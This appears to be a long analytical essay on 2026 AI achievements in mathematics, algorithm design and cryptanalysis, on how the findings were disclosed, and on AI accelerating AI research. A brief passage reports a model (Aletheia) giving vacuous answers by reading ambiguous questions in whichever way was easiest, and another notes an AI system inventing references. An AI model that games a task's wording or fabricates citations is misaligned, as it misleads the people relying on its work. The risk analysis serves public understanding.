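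Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the October results came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, nobody steered the model through the argument. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't check whether the prompts for the other 362 contained useful hints. The most celebrated result, a partial version of the Riemann hypothesis, is also an exception to the usual procedure. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, is about the points where a certain function equals zero, which control how the prime numbers are spaced. The result stunned leading mathematicians, according to The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026), and Leech and colleagues infer that it took far more computing than the average result.

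The following month, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the full Riemann hypothesis and its generalized version with the company's model Claude. This work involved much more human help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) relays Quanta's description of months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude.

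This proof of the year's most famous theorem does not count as unassisted under any strict definition, so it is weaker evidence of autonomy than many of the lesser-known proofs in OpenAI's October release.

The unit distance disproof seems to have needed less help. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that OpenAI was testing a general-purpose model on a collection of Erdős problems when the model produced the proof. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* cites the result as an example of a significant autonomous contribution to research mathematics.

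### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes result is harder to classify, because Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes the 10,000 agents involved as "autonomous" but also as working "under the direction of" OpenAI's mathematicians. The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in 88 hours, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026).

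The origin of the effort is also disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had worked on related problems with Alpöge for about a year, using Claude, OpenAI's Codex and other models. They built on research by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez Zoroa into how an outside force can make a fluid's motion break down. Buckmaster says they had key results on simpler fluid equations by August 15, and that Lean verified the first AI-generated proof on August 22. On September 3, after hearing that news of their progress had reached OpenAI, he contacted a mathematician there. OpenAI says its agents had already started on September 1 and reached their result on September 5.

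Buckmaster also alleges that OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible joint paper because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. OpenAI disputes Buckmaster's account, and TNW found no independent account of the conversations.

OpenAI itself says that it began after hearing rumours that two Millennium Problems had been solved. Knowing that a problem has just become solvable helps a company decide where to spend its computing. A hint about the method would help more, because it would rule out most of the approaches that the agents might otherwise have tried. If the agents had such a hint, the result is weaker evidence that they can find a new idea, but still strong evidence that they can complete a long and difficult argument within four days.

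### What acceptance adds

"Accepted" can mean that experts believe the proof, that a journal has published it, or that Lean has checked it. For a Lean proof, someone must also confirm that the formal statement matches the original problem.

Expert opinion is usually the quickest of these. The Decoder reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the unit distance proof. But there are too few experts to check 722 papers at once. Some of the October papers also depend on others. For example, one paper is about whether an algorithm can decide if any given equation has a solution in fractions. Its 62-page proof uses two other new results from the same release, so a mistake in either would leave a gap. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

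The value of peer review depends on the venue. The AI Scientist, a system built by computer scientist Jeff Clune and his colleagues, generates ideas, runs experiments and writes machine-learning papers. The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference in 2025, and the workshop accepted one. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn’t ready* reports that the system could produce such a paper in 15 hours for about $140. The paper was mediocre by Clune's own account. The system's problems included invented references and duplicated figures.

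The workshop took about 70% of submissions. If each of three ordinary papers had an independent 70% chance, at least one would get in 97% of the time (1 − 0.3³). Even a brilliant system could not exceed 100%, so the likelihood ratio between it and an ordinary one is at most about 1.03. The acceptance does show that the system can write something passable. The time and the price are more informative, because a graduate student might need a semester to write a first workshop paper.

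Lean is much stricter than a workshop reviewer, but it only checks a proof against the formal statement it is given. Suppose a mathematician conjectures that every triangle has a certain property, and the formal version accidentally counts three points on a line as a triangle. A model might then disprove the formal version in a few lines and leave the real conjecture unresolved. Aletheia's 50 vacuous answers show that a model can answer a question other than the one intended, although Aletheia works in ordinary language rather than Lean. Feng and colleagues found that it tended to read an ambiguous question in whichever way was easiest to answer.

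For this reason the Riemann proof needed more than a successful run of Lean. Torres recounts that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed what to check in any such proof. The code must compile and prove the intended theorem, the formal version of that theorem must mean the same as the original, and the proof must not exploit a bug in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge had released a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day, volunteers had confirmed that the code proves the standard formal version of the hypothesis from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean.

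Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, checked the proof separately. All 175,187 files compiled, the theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel found no errors. He also explained why the formal theorems express what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. So the proof is correct, although hardly anyone understands it. The November 22 version of Rubinstein's readable 265-page guide still depended on thirteen unproved assumptions.

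The October release is less settled. About 42% of the results came with complete Lean proofs, but as of October 10 nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. This is less of a worry for the partial Riemann result, because its formal statement is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's own definition. Adamczewski and Bloom had already stated their 68 Erdős problems in Lean, so answers could be compared with a fixed version. The October release included solutions to many of the problems that GPT-6 Astra had failed to solve in their test.

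A proof can also be correct long before anyone has a Lean version. The written proof of the unit distance result was 18 pages long, while the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines. Epoch AI explains that the paper could cite a deep theorem that the Lean version had to derive from first principles.

| | Eigenweights (Aletheia), February | Unit distance, May | Navier–Stokes, September | OpenAI's October release | Riemann hypothesis, November |
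|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | Mathematicians on the project | OpenAI, from Erdős's problems | OpenAI, after rumours of a solution | OpenAI, about 4,000 problems | Alpöge |
| Prompt | Google's researchers; public | OpenAI | OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents | OpenAI; ten public | Alpöge, over months |
| Attempts | No progress on most problems in the wider effort | A collection of problems | Several famous problems | Results on 9% of problems | Repeated, over months |
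| Computing | Unclear | Unclear | About 10,000 agents for 88 hours | On average, three hours of ChatGPT Pro | Unclear |
| Selection and correction | People selected the result; no essential corrections | OpenAI selected it; corrections unclear | Unclear | 3 withdrawals and 14 repairs by October 10 | Expert guidance throughout |
| Write-up | People | Unclear | Paper and Lean proof from OpenAI | AI-written papers | Four-page note and Lean code |
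| Expert opinion | Mathematicians on the project | Nine outside mathematicians agreed | Confidence rests largely on Lean | Varies by paper | Lean specialists agreed |
| Journal review | Submitted | Unclear | Not complete in September | None at release | No full paper to review |
| Lean proof | No | Yes, added later | Yes | 42% of results | Yes |
| Match with the original problem | No formal statement to compare | Outside experts read the written proof | Covers fluids under a smooth outside force | Unconfirmed on October 10 | Yes |

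### Old ideas without credit

Several mathematicians object that some of these results are less original than they look. Melanie Wood said the unit distance proof did not credit very similar ideas in the literature. She told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, that this would be professional malpractice by a person who knew of those ideas.

The complaints about the ten August results were sharper. One improved the best estimate of how tightly balls can fill a space with very many dimensions. Howlett reports in *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* that its central argument first appeared in a 2016 paper by the mathematician Steven Miller and a collaborator, and that Miller accused OpenAI of plagiarism. Another showed that some groups, a kind of algebraic structure, cannot be approximated in a certain way by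 simpler ones. Its key step combined ideas from two papers, from 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of both, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". OpenAI first announced that the problems had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, and later corrected the wording.

The criticism bears on both credit and what the model can do. The least worrying possibility is that the model found a complete answer in the literature, as Aletheia did for five of its 13 Erdős problems. A good search engine might have done the same. A model may also reproduce an answer from its training data without identifying it as such, which Feng and colleagues call "subconscious plagiarism". They found no signs of copying in Aletheia's reasoning in four other cases, but admit that the model could have absorbed the solutions indirectly.

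Howlett attributes new results that combine two published ideas to superhuman patience rather than a profound intellectual leap. That is a reasonable criticism of a claim to mathematical genius, but it isn't very reassuring about harm. An attack on a computer network may consist entirely of known techniques, and a patient search through combinations of them could be what an attacker needs.

Feng and colleagues conclude that many open Erdős problems had remained unsolved because they were obscure rather than difficult. The old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD is probably not the only software flaw to have survived because nobody looked in the right place. A system that is good at solving neglected mathematics problems may therefore have a skill that also helps it find flaws in neglected code, so this conclusion, too, may be less reassuring than it sounds.

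Still, the critics' point narrows the warning. If a model works by combining published ideas, its success is weaker evidence of danger where the crucial knowledge is secret or where people learn it only through laboratory practice. It is also weaker evidence that the model could invent an entirely new kind of attack.

### The features that matter for risk

Autonomy deserves the most weight because it determines who could misuse the model. The Riemann proof shows what a leading number theorist can achieve with months of access to Claude. If the same were true of hacking, the concern would be skilled attackers, who are few and already dangerous. A result from a single prompt suggests that someone with much less skill might get substantial help from the model. That person would still need to know what to ask for and, for many kinds of harm, how to use the answer.

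Cost limits how many people could try. Leech and colleagues put the average October result very roughly at $100 to $1,000, for 1 to 20 million tokens. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding the solutions for the ten August results cost roughly $2,000 in total. The Navier–Stokes agents produced at least 6,500 times as many tokens as the average October result. A large company or a government could pay for such an effort, but few criminals could.

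These prices leave out the failures. In October, OpenAI's model got a result on about one in eleven of the problems it worked on. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each result actually cost about $1,100 to $11,000. That is still cheap for a mathematician who has wanted an answer for decades, and it may be cheap for an attacker too, at least where failed attempts do no harm.

The length of unaided work matters because a serious attack takes many steps. The companies' figures are hard to use for judging this. Three hours of ChatGPT Pro is an amount of computing and doesn't show how long a person would have needed for the same work. The 88 hours of the Navier–Stokes effort were spread over thousands of agents, with some human direction. It would help to know the longest stretch of reasoning that one agent completed without correction, and how often it recovered from its own mistakes.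 OpenAI published summaries of its model's reasoning for only ten of the October results, too few to establish either for the release as a whole.

Theorems are least informative about a model's generality. OpenAI's unit distance model had no special training for mathematics, so its success is better evidence of what general training can do than a specialized theorem prover's would be. The October results also came from most areas of mathematics. Only 78 of the 372 were counterexamples, which a model can sometimes find by searching through many cases, and most of the rest were general arguments. But all of this shows generality only within mathematics, and finding out whether the same model can attack a computer system requires a test of that ability.

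The theorem's importance matters less than any of these. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) points out that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis describes how the primes are spread out but does not help anyone find the two primes that protect a message. A less important theorem could be a stronger warning if a model proved it cheaply and unassisted.

Journal acceptance is a poor warning sign, partly because journals set a higher standard than a warning sign needs. A proof with a small gap that an expert can repair in an afternoon shows nearly the same ability as a perfect one. The fourteen October papers that needed repairs are therefore still evidence of what OpenAI's model can do, even though a referee would have been right to send them back.

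Journals are also too slow. Feng and colleagues say that peer review in mathematics typically takes more than a year. In February 2026, they knew of no autonomous result close to the standard of the top five mathematics journals. By October, Leech and colleagues judged that at least three of OpenAI's new results were at the level of a Fields Medal. A journal that received the eigenweights paper in February and took a year to review it would decide only after all the other results in the table had appeared. The company that runs the model can act much sooner, because it knows the prompt, the number of attempts and the cost on the day the model returns a plausible proof.

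## Algorithmic speedups and the cryptography warnings of late 2026

Unlike a theorem, which only establishes that something is true, a new algorithm gives people a procedure that a computer can follow. If the procedure solves a problem that encryption relies on, people can use it to break the encryption without the AI system that found it. Algorithmic results therefore came closer to direct harm in late 2026 than the rest of AI mathematics did, even though the best-known ones were useless in practice.

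### What a smaller exponent means

Computer scientists measure an algorithm's running time by the number of steps it needs for an input of size n. For example, comparing every name in a list of n names with every other takes roughly n^2 steps. Computer scientists usually focus on the exponent and ignore constant factors, so half of n^2 and ten times n^2 both count as n^2. When the input doubles, an algorithm with exponent 2 takes four times as long, and one with exponent 3 takes eight times as long.

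*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) lowered the exponents in the running times for two famous problems. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether a list of n numbers contains three that add up to zero. Students learn an algorithm that takes about n^2 steps, and decades of research had made it slightly faster without lowering the exponent. The new algorithm takes n^1.9992 steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) is the problem of finding the shortest route between every two points in a network, such as towns on a road map. The textbook method takes n^3 steps for n points, and the new one takes n^2.9995.

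Neither speedup has any direct use. Ignoring constants, the old 3SUM algorithm takes n^2 / n^1.9992 = n^0.0008 times as many steps as the new one. The new algorithm would be twice as fast only when n reached 2^1250, or about 10^376, while the observable universe contains something like 10^80 atoms. On a list of a billion numbers, it would save less than 2% of the steps, and the constants would probably cancel that saving. For shortest paths, a twofold speedup would need a network of 2^2000 points.

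The result does show that an assumption specialists had thought safe was false. Because nobody could lower these exponents, researchers assumed that nobody ever would, and used this hypothesis to explain why they had failed to speed up many other problems too. They did this with reductions, which turn one problem into another. If 3SUM reduces to a problem B, a fast enough algorithm for B would also speed up 3SUM, so anyone who believes that 3SUM is hard should believe that B is hard. Many came to regard one such problem, about finding triangles in sparse networks, as among the most reliably hard in the field.

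Anthropic's model Claude found a faster algorithm for a version of the triangle problem. Researchers had built reductions between problems to argue that they were hard, and those reductions extended the speedup to 3SUM, shortest paths and several other problems, including one that biologists use to compare the folded shapes of RNA molecules. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended the algorithm, and Claude verified the main results in Lean.

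Claude's algorithm modifies a 1982 method for multiplying tables of numbers so that it computes only the entries someone wants. Like several theorems from 2026, it builds on published ideas in an area experts had already explored. The two researchers had tried similar modifications of better-known methods without success.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A more central assumption fell at the end of the month. It concerned the problem of deciding whether a logical formula with n true-or-false variables can be made true by some choice of their values. Trying every choice takes up to 2^n attempts, so each additional variable doubles the work. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the worst cases take exponential time whatever algorithm is used, as Cook (2026) explains in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. A clever algorithm might multiply the work by 1.3 for each new variable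 instead of 2, but under the hypothesis no algorithm could get that factor below some fixed number greater than 1.

OpenAI announced on October 26 that its model had refuted the hypothesis. A day later Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), which an internal Claude model had found and the company had formalized in Lean. The notation 2^o(n) means that the exponent grows more slowly than n, so the factor by which each new variable multiplies the running time falls toward 1 as formulas get longer.

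It falls extremely slowly. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked out when OpenAI's algorithm starts to save effort over trying every possibility. Even the better of its two versions is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables, a number more than 39,000 digits long. No computer could store a formula with that many variables.

Even so, on November 21 *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) used the refutation to derive slightly faster attacks on lattice problems, the basis of some newer encryption. The paper lists its author as ChatGPT, "with a lot of prompting" from Nigel Smart, a cryptographer. Like the algorithm they build on, the attacks involve astronomical sizes, and the paper finds no practical point at which they would overtake conventional ones, so they pose no threat. But a result in pure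 theory had led to an attack on encryption, though an impractical one, in 26 days, and an AI system had done much of the work on both the result and the attack.

### Why encryption turns a speedup into a risk

Since nobody has proved that the problems behind encryption are hard, designers choose keys long enough to make the best known attack impractical. For example, the best public attack on a common type of 256-bit key takes about 2^128 steps, far more than all the world's computers could perform. If an attacker could reduce that to 2^60 steps, the keys would be worthless.

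The 3SUM speedup is tiny compared with this margin. The same proportional cut in the exponent would turn 2^128 steps into about 2^127.95, which saves an attacker less than 4% of the work. The 3SUM hypothesis was a very strong claim because it ruled out any reduction in the exponent. Encryption relies on a much weaker assumption, that nobody finds an enormous shortcut. So the word "refuted" makes the October results sound more threatening to encryption than they were.

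The algorithmic speedups weakened the evidence for trusting modern encryption. Sabin and Olson (2026), in *Tech giants join U.S. in urgent encryption warning*, point out that people trust most modern encryption because most attempts to break it have failed over decades. Such failures are expected if a problem is hard, but they are also fairly likely if it has a weakness that people tend to miss. Experts had failed on 3SUM for decades too, and then an AI system succeeded. Human failure is therefore a poorer guide to what an AI system will fail at, and the poorer it gets, the less reassuring an encryption method's long record becomes.

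Such beliefs have also failed without help from AI. *Beyond LWE* (2026) recounts that in 2022 researchers used ordinary computers to break two candidates for new American encryption standards, SIKE and Rainbow. The attack on Rainbow's lowest security level took an average of 53 hours on a laptop. The same history includes a false alarm from April 2024, when a researcher named Chen announced an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems. Chen withdrew the claim about encryption after two other researchers independently found a mistake in the ninth step. An observer in 2026 would have been right to expect a few broken assumptions regardless of AI, and to wait for new claims to be checked before panicking. Lean has since made some of those checks much faster.

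AI systems had begun with easier targets. In August, Olejnik and Naskrecki (2026) reported in *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* that their AI agents had found failures in eight published cryptographic designs. In every case the designers had misused a hard mathematical problem, and the problem itself remained unbroken. The findings that Anthropic circulated in November concerned the hard problems themselves.

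### The lattice papers

On November 16, Anthropic sent drafts of several papers on lattices to independent cryptographers and the US government. Lattices are regular grids of points, here in hundreds of dimensions. Some problems about them, such as finding the grid point nearest to a given spot, seem to be hard even for quantum computers. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American encryption standards for civilian use, therefore based two of its post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, on lattices. These standards are meant to replace older methods that a large quantum computer could break. ML-KEM is already in Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage, according to *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026).

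Both standards use structured lattices, which have a regular algebraic pattern that makes the encryption more efficient. Ryan explains that the most practical attacks had not used this pattern and were designed as if these lattices were as hard to break as any other. Anthropic's quantum algorithm exploits the pattern.

To see why the algorithm impressed cryptographers but didn't endanger anyone's messages, it helps to picture the lattice as a number of equal blocks. The size of each block is the degree, n, and the number of blocks is the rank. For a fixed rank, the new algorithm's running time is:

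n^O(log n)

The O stands for an unspecified constant. If the constant were 1 and the logarithm were to base 2, a block size of 256 would give 256^8, or 2^64, steps. Doubling the block size to 512 would give 512^9, or 2^81. By comparison, an attack that took 2^n steps would go from 2^256 to 2^512. Bigger blocks therefore add much less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed.

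However, the standards keep the block size n at 256 and get more security by raising the rank, which increases the exponent in the attack's running time. The constant also has a large effect. If it were 16 instead of 1, the 2^64 steps above would become 2^1024. Twenty-one cryptographers had just formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG) to assess findings like these. The group used AI models to optimize the attack and estimate how much computation it would need. Under assumptions that favor the attacker, it found that even 2^1000 quantum operations (a 302-digit number) would be far too few to break the smallest versions of both standards.

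When Anthropic published the papers on November 30, Aaronson and Ryan drew conclusions that sound opposed but can both be right, because Aaronson was writing about how the difficulty grows with n and Ryan was writing about the sizes in use. Aaronson wrote that nobody could any longer regard these structured problems as hard for quantum computers, and expected the field to fall back on unstructured lattices, which need larger keys. He had asked in 2022 why NIST didn't accept the larger keys, and never got an answer that satisfied him. Ryan, writing for the security company Trail of Bits, told organizations that already use the standards to do nothing for now, because they were more likely to expose data by making a mistake in a hurried key change. Their conclusions would converge if the attack improved greatly at n = 256. CIRG expects improvements soon but doesn't know whether they will make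 the standards any easier to break.

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used encryption library, even found the result reassuring. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), he argued that AI companies were evidently attacking the new standards and that this was the best they had found. Anthropic's other results give his argument some support. The company reported no improvement in attacks by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, or in quantum attacks on unstructured lattice systems. According to Otto, three of its papers strengthened confidence in the slower alternative.

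But how reassuring a failed attack is depends on how hard the attacker tried, and outsiders don't know how hard Anthropic tried. CIRG asked AI companies to publish what they tried, which systems resisted and how much work they put into each. Valsorda's argument also holds only if a company with a stronger attack would have published it, which looked doubtful by the end of the week.

### Weaknesses that nobody has described

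On December 2, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography now in use. They did not name the companies or the algorithms, and said the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told those who run classified systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* quotes Edoardo Persichetti, a researcher in mathematical cryptography, calling such a warning "quite rare".

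Eight companies backed the agencies the same evening. Anthropic's two-sentence *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), which Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle also signed, urges organizations to migrate as soon as possible. On December 3, NIST said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and promised an earlier timetable for retiring older standards.

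The warning came two days after the lattice papers. Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, noted that the connection between them was unclear, since the agencies had spoken of several companies and had left the lattice standards in place. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI settled the question in a joint statement on December 5. Researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models "in recent months". The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards, so Zvi had been right that the NSA was responding to unpublished findings. The companies withheld their methods and the dates of discovery.

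Nobody with direct knowledge has said publicly which systems are weak. The NSA told operators to remove some older algorithms but allowed others for now. From this, Valsorda inferred that 256-bit elliptic curves, which help protect web traffic, messages and cryptocurrency, are probably much weaker than people thought. He was less worried about RSA, an older method that relies on the difficulty of factoring. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advised people to assume that both were affected. But Matishak and Martin point out that the methods the NSA told operators to remove already lacked its approval for classified systems, so the list may simply restate old policy.

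Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, reports that the security expert Bruce Schneier heard from a source he trusts that one of these curves, P-256, was "broken". Schneier cautioned that cryptographers use the word differently from other people. They would call a system broken if the best attack on it fell from 2^128 steps to 2^100, even though nobody could carry out that attack. A weakness of that size would fit both the agencies' urgency and their assurance that there was no immediate threat.

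There are reasons to replace vulnerable encryption quickly even if no one can exploit the weakness yet. The NSA warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages, hoping to read them later. Someone who records a message in 2026 and learns to break its encryption in 2031 can read it then, so a secret that has to last ten years is already at risk. Replacement is also slow. Sabin (2026), in *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*, mentions equipment whose encryption stays the same for its entire working life.

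An executive order in June had given federal agencies until 2030 or 2031 to protect their most important systems and until 2035 to finish. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to complete their migration in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended. This is some of the best public evidence that they take the weaknesses seriously, because moving early takes money and engineers' time.

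### Alarm and backlash

Many security experts thought the reaction excessive. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported on December 3 that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to adopt the new algorithms quickly. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, said that people were reading too much into the advisories, which described a strategic priority and not an emergency. Prince had written "Do not ignore this. Do not underestimate it." but then told people to follow the NSA's guidelines. Shostack (2026), in *Pointers to cryptographic analysis*, describes this as walking the warning back and calls the coverage in two leading newspapers breathless. Constantin (2026), in *Prince*, reports that Bitcoin fell to a two-year low.

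On the weekend before November 30, rumours spread that an AI company could break widely used encryption. The lattice attack that emerged on the Monday turned out to be impractical, so it was reasonable for sceptics to expect the same of the next rumour. The December 5 statement makes their scepticism harder to defend, because two companies have now confirmed weaknesses in systems people use. The statement doesn't show that anyone can read private messages, and the companies agree with the agencies that the public faces no immediate threat.

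The case for alarm is that a purely mathematical ability produced a security problem within months. The NSA and its partners made this connection in their statement, where they begin with the models' success on unsolved problems in mathematics and then warn that the same problem-solving ability has "real implications" for encryption. Hutchison (2026), in *AI, Cryptography and the Urgent Race to Rekey*, likewise treats the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs as the start of a story about encryption, under the heading "Math Goes First". The connection carries more weight coming from the agencies because they had seen the undisclosed findings.

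Anthropic and OpenAI won't say when they found the weaknesses, so the mathematical results may not have come first. If the companies found the weaknesses in September, the October algorithms gave them no advance warning. But an outsider could have reasoned in October that a model able to beat decades of expert work on 3SUM might also find weaknesses in encryption, and would have been proved right by December.

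The inference was a good one because both tasks require the model to find a faster way to solve a problem that experts consider hard. A model that can do one is much more likely than other models to be able to do the other, so the likelihood ratio should be well above 1. The ratio should be smaller for a theorem about fluids, which contains no faster algorithm. However, the December findings are a single confirmed case. Anthropic mentioned some unsuccessful attacks on encryption in its lattice work, but most of the models' other failures presumably went unreported.

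Anthropic and OpenAI test what their models can do in cryptography before release. They found the weaknesses through that testing, not by accident while a model was doing something useful, so neither company needed a theorem to know that its models could be dangerous to encryption.

The December findings are poor evidence of how far the ability has spread, because nobody outside the companies knows how many attempts the models needed, what they cost or how much the researchers guided them. Both companies are adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography, which suggests they don't think the danger is confined to one unreleased model.

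### How much to disclose

When Claude Mythos found flaws in software, developers could repair each program and send out an update. A weakness in the mathematics of a cryptographic algorithm can't be repaired this way, so every browser, server and bank card that relies on the algorithm has to switch to another one. Until then, anyone who learns the attack may be able to use it.

Anthropic handled its two sets of findings differently. It gave cryptographers and the government two weeks with the lattice drafts, then published everything so that others could check the work. For the weaknesses in current systems, Anthropic and OpenAI told the government first. The public got a warning without details on December 2, then an admission on December 5 that left out the methods. The difference makes sense, since the lattice attack was harmless and publishing it helps people choose better standards.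 Aaronson thought even the two-week delay was too long, and couldn't see why Anthropic hadn't released the papers as soon as rumours began, given that they endangered no one.

Secrecy is easier to justify when a weakness could do harm, but Sabin and Olson warn that foreign intelligence services would prize any algorithm of this kind, so an AI company that holds one has to guard it for years. The two companies say they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models.

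Hints can also give away unpublished details. Before the lattice papers came out, Charles Hoskinson, one of the cryptographers Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of the main paper's title so that he could later prove he had known about it. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that can't be reversed, but anyone can check whether a guess matches it. Michael DeBono had two AI models guess plausible titles until one matched.

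The December warning revealed the more valuable fact that AI models can find weaknesses in encryption that people rely on. A rival or a hostile government could respond by starting its own search, as OpenAI did after the Navier–Stokes rumours. Two companies had already found weaknesses separately, so a third might too. Secrecy still helps, because the method would be far more useful to an attacker than the hint is. But the chance of independent discovery limits how long secrecy can be expected to work, and it is the best argument for the rapid migration the NSA wants.

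The main harm is to everyone who has to act without the facts. Soghoian complains that the public has to piece the story together from scraps of information. As he understands it, the experts who know more are sworn to secrecy and would lose access to the biggest event of their careers if they spoke. He fears that organizations will panic, rush to replace their encryption, and take down important systems in the process. An administrator who knew that only one type of key was weak could replace those keys first.

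Soghoian also asks whether the NSA already knew about these weaknesses. The agency breaks codes as well as protecting them, and if it had kept the weaknesses secret for its own use, everyone else would have lost years of preparation. There is no public evidence that it did. The government has a formal process for deciding whether to reveal security flaws, but Soghoian thinks it favors secrecy and probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI consulted the government closely about what to disclose and when, so an agency with an interest in reading other people's messages may have influenced how much the public learned.

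Organizations can start on some precautions before they are told which algorithm is weak. CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine two encryption methods with different mathematical foundations so that an attacker has to break both. It also recommends designing systems so that their owners can quickly replace an encryption method if it fails.

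## AI that speeds up AI research

Unlike a faster algorithm for 3SUM, a faster way to train or run an AI model might make the next advance easier to find. The company that owns it can use the compute this saves to build a better model, and that model can look for further savings. A big enough breakthrough in AI research is therefore a dangerous capability in itself, so nobody has to infer a separate one from it.

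How much AI can speed up AI research depends on whether each gain leads to a smaller or larger one. Suppose an AI system makes research 10% faster, the better model that results adds another 5%, the next adds 2.5%, and so on. The total gain would level off at about 20%. If each gain instead led to a slightly larger one, progress would keep accelerating until something else ran short, such as computer chips. People who study AI research disagree about which of these is happening at the leading companies, and about whether anyone would notice in time if the gains started to grow.

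### AlphaEvolve and what came after

Google DeepMind announced an early example, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. It is a coding agent in which Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the next round starts from the best versions. Google had already used it to find a better rule for assigning jobs to machines in its data centers, which freed an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. AlphaEvolve also made a multiplication routine used in training Gemini 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

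Gemini had therefore helped to train its own successor, but this would save only one day in a 100-day training run. A routine that runs at 1.23 times its old speed takes about 19% less time. If that shortened the whole run by only 1%, the routine can have taken up only about 5% of the run, and even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that. In 2025, AlphaEvolve was good evidence that AI could contribute to its own development, but it gave little reason to think the contribution was dangerous.

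Later figures are much larger, though they measure different things. Anthropic regularly tests whether each new model can make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reported that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The starting code must have had a lot of room for improvement, because nobody could get a 52-fold gain from code that experts had already tuned, as Google's had been. Still, results on the same test improved greatly in eleven months. On Anthropic's hardest and vaguest coding tasks, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026.

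Anthropic also reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2021–2025. The company acknowledges in *When AI builds itself* that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code regardless of quality. All of these figures describe parts of the work, but the risk depends on how fast the models themselves improve, which is harder to measure.

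### A threshold proposed in 2025

*How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a short note from the research organization Forethought, suggested what a company should measure and when it should stop, two months before Google announced AlphaEvolve. Forethought presents the note as rough and tentative. It is mainly about software progress, meaning better algorithms, data and methods that let a company get the same ability from less computing power.

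Forethought fears that AI could make this kind of progress very fast just when companies ought to be most careful. A company might then develop superhuman hacking or persuasion before it had safeguards, or one company might gain enormous power by controlling a workforce of AI systems. Rivals would also find it harder to stay calm. When progress depends on chips, each company can rule out a sudden leap by roughly counting the others' chips, but it has no similar way to count their ideas.

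The note's capability threshold is an AI system that could triple the pace of software progress compared with 2020–23. If the computing needed for a given level of ability used to halve every twelve months, it would then halve every four months. After a year, the company would need an eighth as much computing, instead of half.

To leave time to prepare, Forethought recommends acting on either of two early warning signs:

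- The pace of software progress has already doubled, and AI is a plausible cause. The company has made three years' worth of progress in eighteen months, which is long enough to make a lucky streak unlikely. If AI is very probably the cause, one year's worth in six months is enough.
- AI can do so many research tasks by itself that a tripling might come soon. This sign is for the case where progress jumps from normal to triple with little time in between.

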